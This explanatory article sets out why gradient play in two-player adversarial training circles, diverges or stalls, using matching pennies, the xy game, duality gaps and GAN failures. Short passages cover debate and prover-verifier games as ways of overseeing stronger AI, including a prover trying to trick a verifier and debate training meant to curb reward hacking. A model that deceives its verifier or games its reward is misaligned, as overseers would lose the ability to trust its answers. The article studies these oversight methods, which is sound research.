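# Non-convergence of gradient descent in adversarial two-player training

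## What would it mean for two-player training to converge?

Most machine-learning models learn by minimising one number, called the loss. For a network that labels photographs, the loss measures the network's errors, and training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) until the loss is small. Adversarial two-player training uses two networks, or one network in two roles, and gives each player a loss that also depends on what the other player does. Researchers have used it to generate images, to reach superhuman play in Go and poker, and more recently to train language models that argue against each other before a judge. In the theory behind these methods, the goal is usually an equilibrium, a state in which neither player could do better by changing alone, but training often fails to reach one.

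Gradient descent on a single loss $L$ computes the gradient $\nabla L$, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way. With step size $\eta$, the loss changes by about $-\eta\|\nabla L\|^2$, so every small step lowers the same fixed function unless the gradient is zero.

Two players lose this guarantee. Suppose player 1 has loss $L_1$, player 2 has loss $L_2$, and both step downhill at once. Writing $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ for gradients with respect to each player's own weights, player 1's loss changes by about

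$$-\eta\,\|\nabla_1 L_1\|^2 \;-\; \eta\,\nabla_2 L_1\cdot\nabla_2 L_2 .$$

The second term comes from the opponent's step and can have either sign. If the two losses are exact opposites, it equals $+\eta\|\nabla_2 L_1\|^2$, so player 1's loss can rise overall even though its own step lowers it. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) show more generally, in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, that the players' combined gradients need not be the gradient of any single function. When they aren't, the joint updates don't descend a single function, and the engineer has no single number to measure progress with.

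### Matching pennies

The smallest useful example is a children's game in which two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the two match and loses one to Odd if they differ. This is a zero-sum game, since one player's gain is always the other's loss. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to some other fixed number, which leaves the equilibria unchanged. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not add up to a constant, so the players may share some interests and clash over others.

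Let Even show heads with probability $p$ and Odd with probability $q$. Even's expected payoff is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, and Odd's is the negative of that. Take $p=0.8$ and $q=0.6$. Even's payoff rises with $p$ at a rate of 0.4, while Odd's falls with $q$ at a rate of 1.2. With step size 0.1, Even moves to 0.84 and Odd to 0.48. Each player followed its own gradient, yet Even's expected payoff fell from 0.12 to about −0.03. Odd now slightly favours tails, so Even's best response is now tails, and Even has moved away from it.

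That was simultaneous gradient play, in which both players step at the same time. It is usually called gradient descent-ascent (GDA) when one player minimises the function that the other maximises. In alternating gradient play, the players take turns. Even moves to 0.84, then Odd responds to 0.84 instead of 0.8 and moves to 0.464. The difference is small here, but it can determine whether play converges. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) gives a zero-sum game in which a learning rule, started from the same point, converges to an equilibrium under alternating updates but doesn't approach any equilibrium under simultaneous ones. The rule belongs to the regret-matching family, which poker programs use, so the result doesn't settle how update order affects gradient steps.

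At $p=q=\tfrac12$ neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. It is a mixed equilibrium because the players randomise. It is not strict, because a strict equilibrium is one where any unilateral change lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, and here, if Odd plays half and half, Even earns zero on average whatever Even does. A player who drifts away from this equilibrium therefore has no incentive to return until the other player drifts too.

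In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first, knowing that the other, the follower, will respond optimally. If Even must announce $p$, Odd will choose whichever side Even shows less often, so Even's payoff is $-|2p-1|$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. This matches the Nash equilibrium, as the leader's choice always does in zero-sum games with finitely many actions when the players may randomise. If they may not randomise, the match fails, because a leader who has to name a side loses a penny every time. When the players are neural networks, there is no general guarantee that the order of commitment makes no difference.

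### GANs, prover-verifier games and debate

*Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs a generator, which turns random noise into synthetic data such as images, with a discriminator, which outputs the probability that an item is real. Training rewards the discriminator for telling real items from synthetic ones, and the generator for producing items that the discriminator classifies as real. In the basic version, the discriminator $D$ maximises and the generator $G$ minimises the same value, which is the average of $\log D(x)$ over real items plus the average of $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ over noise inputs $z$. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (Barnett, 2018) shows that the best discriminator against a fixed generator outputs $p_r(x)/(p_r(x)+p_G(x))$, where $p_r$ and $p_G$ are the densities of real and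 generated data. If the discriminator always responds this way, the generator does best exactly when the two densities match, and the discriminator then outputs one half for every item. If the generator instead responds to a fixed discriminator, it does best by mapping every noise input to the single item the discriminator rates most likely to be real, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains.

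In a prover-verifier game, a powerful but untrusted network (the prover) sends a message to a weaker, trusted network (the verifier), which must answer a yes-or-no question. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct. The two cooperate when "yes" is correct and compete when it isn't, so the game is general-sum. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the plus sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to check that spot. When there was no plus, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The goal is a verifier that accepts every true "yes" when given the right proof and that no prover can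 trick into accepting a false one.

Debate began as a proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors. In OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), two agents argue and a human judge decides who wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version. One player, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticises the solution. A weaker language model, whose weights stay fixed, then votes eight times on whether Alice wins. If six votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum. A single network plays both roles, so Alice's gradients and Bob's update the same weights. The rewards depend on the judge's votes and not directly on whether the solution is correct. Debate therefore relies on the hope that being right is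 the best way to win when both players are skilled.

### Four questions inside one claim

The statement that training will "converge to the honest equilibrium" combines several claims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines the argument a developer would need before deploying a debate-trained system, treats these claims separately, and the rest of this discussion does too.

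Matching pennies has an equilibrium only if the players can randomise, because otherwise one of them always wants to switch. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium when randomising is allowed. His proof concerns strategies, which are probabilities of taking each action. A network can play only the strategies its weights can compute, and some strategies and mixtures of strategies don't correspond to any setting of the weights. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a Nash equilibrium between two networks may not exist, since the losses of neural networks are generally not convex in their weights.

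Even if training converges, the equilibrium may not be one that anyone wanted. In the prover-verifier game, Anil and colleagues found a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover. No message helps the prover if the verifier ignores them all, and the verifier loses nothing by ignoring messages that carry no information. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives the most direct positive result for debate, in a version where one player argues and the other assigns probabilities to the claims. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the arguing player gives the correct answer with probability at least $1-5\epsilon$, for a small error parameter $\epsilon$. The theorem requires that the arguing player only make claims whose answers it knows, and that the conclusion not depend on a small set of evidence. It also assumes a training method that reaches the equilibrium.

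The safety case sketch acknowledges that there is little evidence that training approaches equilibrium. Its evidence for convergence to a local equilibrium is that returns from further training diminish and outputs look roughly reasonable. Its evidence that training could find the right equilibrium in reasonable time is a result about games small enough to write out as a table, and debate between language models is too large for that. OpenAI conceded in 2018 that there was no guarantee that debate would arrive at optimal play or correct statements.

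Training must also stay at the equilibrium once it gets there. If both players in matching pennies start with exactly a one-half probability of heads, both gradients are zero and neither player moves. But a slight change to either player's probability makes them circle the equilibrium, and real training constantly causes such changes because it estimates gradients from random samples. Kenton and colleagues give a practical reason why staying there matters. In mathematics, an engineer can check a model's answers and keep the best version. Where no answer key exists, nobody can tell which version was best, so training has to stay at a good policy.

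### The duality gap

The duality gap is a standard measure of how far a pair of strategies in a zero-sum game is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other's strategy stays fixed. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. Some authors call this quantity, or a scaled version of it, exploitability.

In the earlier example, with $p=0.8$ and $q=0.6$, Even's expected payoff is 0.12. Odd favours heads, so Even's best response is to show heads every time, which earns 0.2, a gain of 0.08. Even also favours heads, so Odd's best response is to show tails every time, which earns 0.6 instead of −0.12, a gain of 0.72. The gap is $0.08+0.72=0.8$, and nearly all of it is Odd's gain from exploiting Even's predictability. In general, the gap in this game is $|2p-1|+|2q-1|$.

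The simultaneous step to $(0.84, 0.48)$ reduces the gap to 0.72, even though it moves the pair farther from $(0.5, 0.5)$ in straight-line distance. A smaller gap after a single step is therefore weak evidence of progress. The gap is also hard to compute for neural networks, because it requires each player's best response, and usually the only way to look for one is more training. If that training finds no profitable deviation, the search may just have been poor.

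### The average and the last iterate

Suppose Even and Odd cycle forever through the pairs $(0.8, 0.5)$, $(0.5, 0.2)$, $(0.2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 0.8)$. Each pair has a duality gap of 0.6, but their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, has a gap of zero. The average over all steps therefore converges to $(0.5, 0.5)$, while the last iterate, meaning the strategies at the latest step, does not converge.

Classical theory mostly concerns the players' average strategies. A player's regret is how much better the best fixed strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have done than the strategies actually played. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) restates the central result that, in a zero-sum matrix game, the duality gap of the average strategies equals the players' summed regrets divided by the number of steps. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps,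 this gap shrinks to zero. The formula does not constrain the last iterate, which can cycle or behave chaotically in the same games.

In matching pennies, the players can use their average strategies by writing each one down as a single probability. For a language model, playing the average strategy means keeping every past version and drawing one at random for each use. In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) say they require last-iterate convergence because this would take enormous storage and computation.

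Averaging the weights takes little compute, but it is a different operation. For example, a network might have two hidden units, each of which passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise. If the first unit's input and output weights are both 1 and the second's are both −1, the network returns its input unchanged. Swapping the two units doesn't change this. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes every weight zero, so the resulting network always outputs zero. As *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) notes, networks with very different weights can compute similar functions, so averaging weights can only be expected to work when the networks lie in the same small region of weight space.

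In practice, averaging weights has had mixed results. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. This is a two-player game between the walker's policy and an adjustable penalty for breaking the limit. The learning curves looked smooth when averaged across several training runs, but within a single run the walker swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. They call weight averaging ineffective for deep networks. But in *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training*, Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues (2018) found that averaging a generator's weights over time improved its images on several datasets. Successive versions from one run may well be close enough for their average to make sense. Weight averaging is a useful heuristic, but it lacks the guarantee that covers averaged strategies,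 and practitioners usually deploy the last iterate or something near it.

### How training fails to arrive

The four repeating pairs above illustrate *circling*, in which the players move around the equilibrium without getting closer to it. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) describes circling in GANs, where the generator concentrates on whatever the discriminator currently accepts, the discriminator learns to reject it, and the generator moves on to something else.

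Moskovitz and colleagues show that if one player minimises $xy$ over $x$ and the other maximises it over $y$, simultaneous gradient steps of any fixed positive size make the pair $(x, y)$ spiral outward from the equilibrium at zero, with each circuit wider than the last. *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2020) constructs a game in which every reasonable gradient method must either diverge to infinite losses or cycle.

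*Stalling* happens when a player's gradient nearly vanishes even though the player could still improve substantially. Barnett describes how, in the basic GAN, a discriminator that confidently rejects every synthetic image leaves the generator with almost no gradient. The weights stop moving, so the training curve looks much like that of a successful run.

The remaining case is *settling at a bad point*. Training stops at a point where small perturbations die out, but that point is either not an equilibrium or an unwanted one. The duality gap can detect a point that is not an equilibrium, because some player could still gain by making a large enough change. But it is zero at any equilibrium, including unwanted ones. For example, if the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends noise, neither can gain by changing alone.

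## Why does gradient play circle or spiral outward in simple games?

The game $xy$, in which one player minimises over $x$ and the other maximises over $y$, is matching pennies without the limits on the probabilities. Substituting $y=2p-1$ for Even's probability $p$ and $x=2q-1$ for Odd's probability $q$ turns Even's expected payoff into $xy$ and puts the equilibrium at $(0,0)$. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this game as its minimal example of cycling, and a few lines of algebra show how it behaves.

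### The game $xy$, step by step

If both players move continuously instead of in steps, $x$ changes at the rate $-y$ and $y$ at the rate $x$. The squared distance from the equilibrium, $x^2+y^2$, then changes at the rate $2x(-y)+2y(x)=0$, because the pair always moves at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium. The pair therefore travels around a circle, returning to its starting point every $2\pi$ units of time without getting closer to the equilibrium.

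A real update has to take a step of some length, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. If both players step at once with step size $\eta$, the new squared distance is

$$(x-\eta y)^2+(y+\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, each step increases the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1%, so after 100 steps the pair is about 1.64 times as far away as at the start. One circuit takes about 63 steps and ends 37% farther out.

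Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With $\eta=0.01$, the players need 1,000 steps to turn through roughly the same angle, and they end up 5% farther from the equilibrium than they started. Engineers often shrink the step size during training, which can keep the players from moving outward without limit. With steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of about 1.9 in total, though no step reduces it.

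Suppose instead that the players take turns, so that $x$ moves to $x'=x-\eta y$ and $y$ then responds to the new value, moving to $y'=y+\eta x'$. The two squares change by

$$x'^2-x^2=-\eta y(x'+x),\qquad y'^2-y^2=\eta x'(y'+y).$$

When we add these, the two terms in $x'y$ cancel, so $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ has the same value after each round as before it. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the corresponding law for games with any number of variables and a payoff of the form $x^\top My$. For $\eta$ below 2, the points with a given value of $x^2+y^2-\eta xy$ form an ellipse, and the pair stays on it forever. With $\eta=0.1$, the ellipse is nearly a circle, and its farthest point from the origin is only about 5% farther away than its nearest.

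Bailey and colleagues count $\eta=2$ among the safe step sizes, but at that value their bound places no limit on play, and the ellipse becomes two parallel lines. From $(1,0)$, play moves to $(1,2)$, $(-3,-4)$, and $(5,6)$, and continues outward.

Taking turns therefore removes the outward drift, but the same conservation law also keeps the pair orbiting $(0,0)$ without reaching it, so training never finishes. Bailey and colleagues illustrate this by tracking a cat-shaped region of starting points. At step size 0.2, 24 simultaneous steps enlarge the cat's area about 2.6-fold, while alternating steps distort the cat but leave its area unchanged. If every starting point converged to the equilibrium, the area would have to shrink to zero. Physicists use the same alternating scheme, called leapfrog integration, to compute planetary orbits because it prevents the simulated planets from steadily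 gaining energy.

### Which step sizes contract

Close to an equilibrium, a smooth game behaves much like its linear approximation, so this calculation carries over to larger games. Let $w$ hold the weights of both players, and let $\xi(w)$ be the vector made of each player's gradient of its own loss with respect to its own weights. The game Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$. If the pair is off the equilibrium by a small amount $\delta$, a simultaneous step changes $\delta$ to about $(I-\eta J)\delta$. Along an eigenvector of $J$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the step multiplies the deviation by $1-\eta\lambda$, and

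$$|1-\eta\lambda|^2=1-2\eta\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)+\eta^2|\lambda|^2.$$

The eigenvalue may be a complex number. Its real part measures how strongly play contracts in that direction and its imaginary part how fast play rotates. The deviation shrinks only if the real part is positive and

$$\eta<\frac{2\,\mathrm{Re}(\lambda)}{|\lambda|^2}.$$

Play converges from every nearby starting point if the step size is below this bound for every eigenvalue. In the game $xy$, the eigenvalues are $i$ and $-i$. Their real part is zero, so the bound is zero and no positive step size is small enough.

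Rotation can force a much smaller step size even when there is some contraction. If $\lambda=0.1$, any step size below 20 converges. If $\lambda=0.1\pm10i$, the contraction is just as strong, but the step size has to stay below about 0.002. Letcher and colleagues list slow convergence as a separate problem from cycling, since a method can converge in principle and still be too slow to use.

*Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Yu, 2019) gives the exact conditions for convergence in bilinear games, those with payoff $x^\top My$, assuming the matrix $M$ is invertible. The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian are then $\pm i\sigma$ for each singular value $\sigma$ of $M$, so simultaneous steps always diverge. Under alternating steps, each pair of directions has two growth factors whose product is always 1. They can't both be smaller than 1, so alternating steps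 don't converge either. Zhang and Yu call the outcome a limit cycle, although that term usually means a loop that attracts nearby paths, and here every starting point has its own orbit. Giving one player a larger step size doesn't help, because only the product of the two step sizes enters the equations.

### The potential part and the rotational part

Any square matrix splits in exactly one way into a symmetric matrix and an antisymmetric one:

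$$J=S+A,\qquad S=\tfrac12(J+J^\top),\qquad A=\tfrac12(J-J^\top).$$

Balduzzi and colleagues introduced this split to analyse gradient play, and Letcher and colleagues give a fuller account. In continuous time, the squared length of a small deviation $\delta$ changes at the rate $-2\,\delta^\top J\delta$. The antisymmetric part $A$ doesn't affect this rate, because $\delta^\top A\delta = 0$ for every $\delta$. So $S$ alone determines whether the deviation grows or shrinks at a given moment, while $A$ turns it.

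If $A$ is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and simultaneous play is ordinary gradient descent on a single function. If $S$ is zero everywhere, Letcher and colleagues call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. Continuous play then conserves $\tfrac12\|\xi\|^2$, which for $xy$ is half the squared distance from the equilibrium.

Monotone games lie between these extremes. In these games $S$ never has a negative eigenvalue, so two points moving under continuous play never get farther apart. The game $xy$ is a borderline case of a monotone game because its $S$ is zero.

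In a zero-sum game where one player minimises $f(x,y)$ and the other maximises it, $S$ contains only each player's own curvature, given by the second derivatives of $f$ in $x$ alone and, with the sign reversed, in $y$ alone. $A$ contains the mixed derivatives, which measure how one player's move changes the other's gradient. Conflict therefore produces rotation only if the players' choices interact. In one of Letcher and colleagues' examples, one player minimises $x^2+y^2$ and the other maximises it. This game is zero-sum but has no rotation, since $x$ goes straight to zero while $y$ diverges to infinity. Another of their examples has losses $x(y-b)$ and $-(x-a)y$, for constants $a$ and $b$. These losses don't add up to a constant, yet play circles the point $(a,b)$ exactly as it circles the origin in the game $f(x,y)=xy$.

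General-sum games usually have both parts. Suppose the players minimise $cxy$ and $dxy$ respectively, for constants $c$ and $d$. The eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{cd}$. If $c$ and $d$ have opposite signs, the eigenvalues are imaginary, and simultaneous steps spiral outward even when the payoffs are far from zero-sum, as with $c=1$ and $d=-\tfrac12$. If the signs agree, one eigenvalue is positive and one is negative, so play approaches the origin along one line and leaves it along another. With $c=d=1$, the players have the same loss. The origin is still a Nash equilibrium because neither player can change a loss of zero by moving alone, but both can reduce their loss by moving together, and gradient play moves away from the origin in a direction that does this.

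Shared interests don't guarantee that an equilibrium is stable. The prover-verifier game is general-sum, so it probably has both parts, in proportions that change with the weights.

### Why averages still converge

The link between low regret and good average strategies has a short proof. In a matrix game, let $x_t$ and $y_t$ be the players' probability vectors at step $t$, and let $x_t^\top My_t$ be the payoff that the first player maximises and the second minimises. After $T$ steps, their regrets are

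$$R_1=\max_x\sum_t x^\top My_t-\sum_t x_t^\top My_t,\qquad R_2=\sum_t x_t^\top My_t-\min_y\sum_t x_t^\top My.$$

When we add the two, the payoffs that the players actually received cancel. Dividing by $T$, and writing $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies, gives

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{T}=\max_x x^\top M\bar y-\min_y\bar x^\top My.$$

The right-hand side is the duality gap of the averaged strategies. The cancellation works only in a zero-sum (or constant-sum) game. Going from averaged payoffs to averaged strategies requires a payoff that is linear in each player's strategy, but a neural network's loss is not linear in its weights.

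How fast the gap shrinks depends on the learning rule. For games with two actions per player, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, list regret bounds of order $\sqrt T$ for standard regularised learning, order $T^{1/5}$ when the players take turns, and a constant bound for optimistic methods, which correct each step using the previous gradient. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) gives a $1/T$ convergence rate for the averages when players alternate gradient steps, including for a version that halves the step size whenever a running error total grows too large.

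The averages can diverge even when play circles the equilibrium. In the game $xy$, each step changes $x$ by $-\eta y$, so the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_0-x_T)/(\eta T)$. Under alternating steps, $x_T$ stays bounded, so this average approaches zero. Starting from $(1,0)$ with $\eta=0.1$, it is within about 0.02 of zero after 1,000 steps. Under simultaneous steps, the swings in $x_T$ grow exponentially, so the average diverges too. In matching pennies, the averages can't diverge this way because probabilities stay between 0 and 1.

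In general-sum games, the players' payoffs don't cancel, so low regret guarantees only that the record of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are joint distributions over both players' actions from which neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single action. The guarantee is weak because such a distribution can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, each of which has an alternative that does better whatever the opponent does (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017, *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*).

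### Where the last iterate goes in matrix games

Multiplicative weights, a standard low-regret rule for matrix games, also has this problem. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is the payoff that action would have earned, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In matching pennies, the continuous-time version of this rule conserves the product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$. The product is largest at the equilibrium and falls to zero at the boundary, where at least one player stops randomising. Discrete steps lower the product. With $\eta=0.5$, one simultaneous step moves $(p,q)$ from $(0.8,0.6)$ to about $(0.83,0.45)$, and the product drops from 0.0384 to 0.0349.

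*Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that this happens in every zero-sum game with an interior equilibrium, in which both players use all their actions. The paper measures distance from equilibrium by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and shows that it never decreases. Play moves away from the equilibrium and towards the boundary. In matching pennies, the duality gap at the boundary is at least 1, worse than the 0.8 at $(0.8,0.6)$.

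The drift also occurs under other learning rules and step sizes. Bailey and Piliouras extend the result to players with different or decreasing step sizes, and to a wider family of rules that includes gradient descent. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021) find that strategies diverge from the set of Nash equilibria even with noise, when players draw their actions at random and learn from the resulting payoffs.

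In continuous time, we can study how play evolves without any drift caused by discrete steps. Mertikopoulos and colleagues do this for a family of rules called follow the regularised leader. At each moment, a player chooses the strategy that maximises its total payoff so far minus a convex penalty, which keeps the strategy from jumping to a single action. Different penalties give different rules, including multiplicative weights and a form of gradient play.

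In zero-sum games with an interior equilibrium, play is Poincaré recurrent: from almost every starting point, it returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof uses the same two properties as the alternating version of $xy$. First, the flow preserves volume if we track the differences between the actions' accumulated payoffs instead of the probabilities, because the payoffs of a player's own actions depend only on what the opponent is doing. Second, a conserved quantity keeps those differences bounded. Poincaré proved in 1890, while studying the motion of three bodies under gravity, that any system with both properties must keep returning.

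When no equilibrium uses every action, play gradually abandons the actions that no equilibrium uses and then circles among the rest. It converges only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and neither player randomises in it. Either way, each player's average regret falls at the rate $1/t$, faster than the worst-case rate in discrete time, so an engineer who tracked only regret couldn't tell whether the strategies were converging.

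Recurrent play can also be unpredictable. Matching pennies has one free probability per player, so a conserved quantity confines each continuous path to a closed curve. Rock-paper-scissors has two free probabilities per player, which allows much more complicated motion. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, modelled two players who adjust how often they choose each move to raise their average scores. In the zero-sum version, they found Hamiltonian chaos, in which some starting points lead to regular orbits and others to irregular ones. When they made the payoffs non-zero-sum, they found chaotic transients. In a chaotic region, two runs that start almost identically can soon diverge, so the strategy at a given step of one run is a poor guide to the next run.

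### When plain gradient steps converge

What $xy$ lacks is curvature in each player's own variable. Adding some gives

$$f(x,y)=\tfrac{\mu}{2}x^2+xy-\tfrac{\mu}{2}y^2,$$

which has the same equilibrium and eigenvalues $\mu\pm i$. With $\mu=0.1$, the eigenvalue condition allows any step size below about 0.198. At $\eta=0.1$, 100 simultaneous steps now reduce the distance from the equilibrium to about 61% of its starting value, where the same steps on $xy$ increased it 1.64-fold. At $\eta=0.3$ the pair spirals outward again. Curvature on one side is enough in this game. If we drop the $y^2$ term, the real part of the eigenvalues falls to $\mu/2$, and step sizes below $\mu$ still converge.

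The general version requires $f$ to be strongly convex in $x$ and strongly concave in $y$. This means that $f$ curves upward in every direction of $x$, and downward in every direction of $y$, at a rate of at least $\mu>0$. Suppose also that the joint gradient $\xi$ never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the weights. Expanding the square, as in the calculation for $xy$, shows that one simultaneous step from $w_t$ to $w_{t+1}$ satisfies

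$$\|w_{t+1}-w^*\|^2\le(1-2\eta\mu+\eta^2L^2)\,\|w_t-w^*\|^2,$$

where $w^*$ is the equilibrium. Any step size below $2\mu/L^2$ therefore converges from every starting point, and it is the last iterate that converges.

Even with this guarantee, convergence can be slow. The bound is tightest at $\eta=\mu/L^2$, where each step removes a fraction $\mu^2/L^2$ of the squared distance. If $L$ is 100 times $\mu$, halving the distance can take about 14,000 steps. No zero-sum matrix game has the curvature that this theorem needs, because expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. In matching pennies, no fixed step size brings simultaneous gradient play to the equilibrium unless someone changes the payoffs to add curvature. Unlike plain gradient steps, extragradient and optimistic methods can converge on bilinear games without any curvature.

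## What went wrong in GAN training, and what repaired it?

Near its equilibrium, a GAN can behave almost exactly like the game $xy$, because neither network has any curvature of its own there. This explains one way GAN training fails. Researchers had already run into two others with different causes: a discriminator so accurate that the generator stops learning, and a generator that produces only a few kinds of item.

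### When the discriminator is too good

The original GAN theory assumes a discriminator that always responds optimally. The generator's loss is then twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated data distributions, plus a constant. This divergence is zero when they match and never exceeds $\log 2$. The theory therefore suggests training the discriminator almost to optimality before each generator step. In practice this makes the generator's updates worse, and *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why.

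A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers. A generator that makes such images from 100 random numbers can reach only a thin region of that space, with at most 100 dimensions. Real photographs probably occupy a thin region too, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. Two thin regions in a large space hardly ever overlap, just as two threads hanging in a room rarely touch. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that a perfect discriminator exists under these conditions. It outputs 1 on real images and 0 on generated ones, and its output is constant around almost all of them.

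The Jensen-Shannon divergence then equals $\log 2$ however close together the sheets lie. For example, suppose the only real item is the number 0 and the generator always outputs $\theta$. The divergence is $\log 2$ at both $\theta=5$ and $\theta=0.001$, and it drops to zero only at $\theta=0$. Its gradient is therefore zero at every other $\theta$, so gradient descent on this loss doesn't move the generator toward 0.

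A discriminator in training is only approximately optimal, but the theorem still bounds the generator's gradient. If the discriminator's values and slopes are within $\epsilon$ of the optimal ones, the gradient is smaller than $M\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$, where $M$ measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a convolutional GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator against it. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even after 25 passes, when the generator's images looked good. Within 4,000 discriminator steps, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude.

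The original GAN paper had already offered a workaround, now called the non-saturating loss. The generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$, which gives it a large gradient when the discriminator rejects its items. Arjovsky and Bottou work out what this update does if the discriminator is optimal and both distributions have densities. It descends

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_G\,\|\,p_r)-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_G\,\|\,p_r),$$

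where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and JSD the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The second term has the wrong sign and pushes the distributions apart. The first charges heavily for items that look unlike real data but very little for leaving out whole categories of real data. A GAN trained this way could therefore produce convincing images with little variety, which matched what people were seeing.

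When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated the frozen-generator experiment with this loss, the gradients grew instead of vanishing. They also became noisier, and following them made the images worse. The paper also proves that the updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's errors are independent random noise. Arjovsky and Bottou concede that this assumption is too strong, so the measured gradients are better evidence than the theorem.

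### Mode collapse and the order of min and max

Mode collapse occurs when a generator produces only a few of the kinds of item in the data. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* describes an ordinary GAN trained on points in the plane, grouped into eight clusters around a circle. The GAN put nearly all its output on one cluster at a time and kept moving around the circle without ever covering all eight at once. A GAN trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly, cycling through a series of digit-like blobs.

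The usual explanation for mode collapse is the order in which the players respond. A GAN is supposed to solve $\min_G\max_D$, where the discriminator responds to the generator. In the reverse order, $\max_D\min_G$, the generator responds to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to produce a single item. Gradient steps don't clearly implement either order. But each generator step treats the discriminator as fixed, so *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* describes each generator step as a partial collapse towards a single point.

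A small example shows how much the order can matter. Suppose the real data are the numbers $-1$ and $1$, equally often, and the generator can produce only one number, $\theta$. The discriminator gives each number $x$ a score of $ax+bx^2$, where $a$ and $b$ lie between $-1$ and $1$ and a higher score means "more likely fake". The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises, the score of the generated number minus the average score of the real ones:

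$$a\theta+b(\theta^2-1).$$

If the generator commits first, the discriminator can raise the payoff to $|\theta|+|\theta^2-1|$, which is never below 1. If the discriminator commits first, its best choice is $a=b=0$, which gives a payoff of 0, because any other choice lets the generator push the payoff below zero. A zero-sum game has a Nash equilibrium only if these two values are equal, so this game has none unless the players randomise. Checking each value of $\theta$ shows that there isn't even a local equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by a small change. The equilibrium is missing because the generator is too weak to reproduce the data. A generator that could output $-1$ and $1$ equally often would match the data, and would form an equilibrium with a completely flat discriminator.

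Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, show through theory and numerical experiments that GAN games can lack even local Nash equilibria, in which case no optimiser can reach one. They propose a weaker target, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator adjust to the generator's move, but only within a limited distance.

Even when GAN training settles, it may not settle at a Nash equilibrium. In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), Berard, Gidel and colleagues examined the joint gradient field of trained GANs and found substantial rotation around the points where training came to rest, much as expected from the small examples. Those points were often saddle points of the generator's own loss, so changing the generator's weights in some directions would still have lowered its loss. The GANs performed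 very well anyway, so good images are weak evidence that training has reached a Nash equilibrium.

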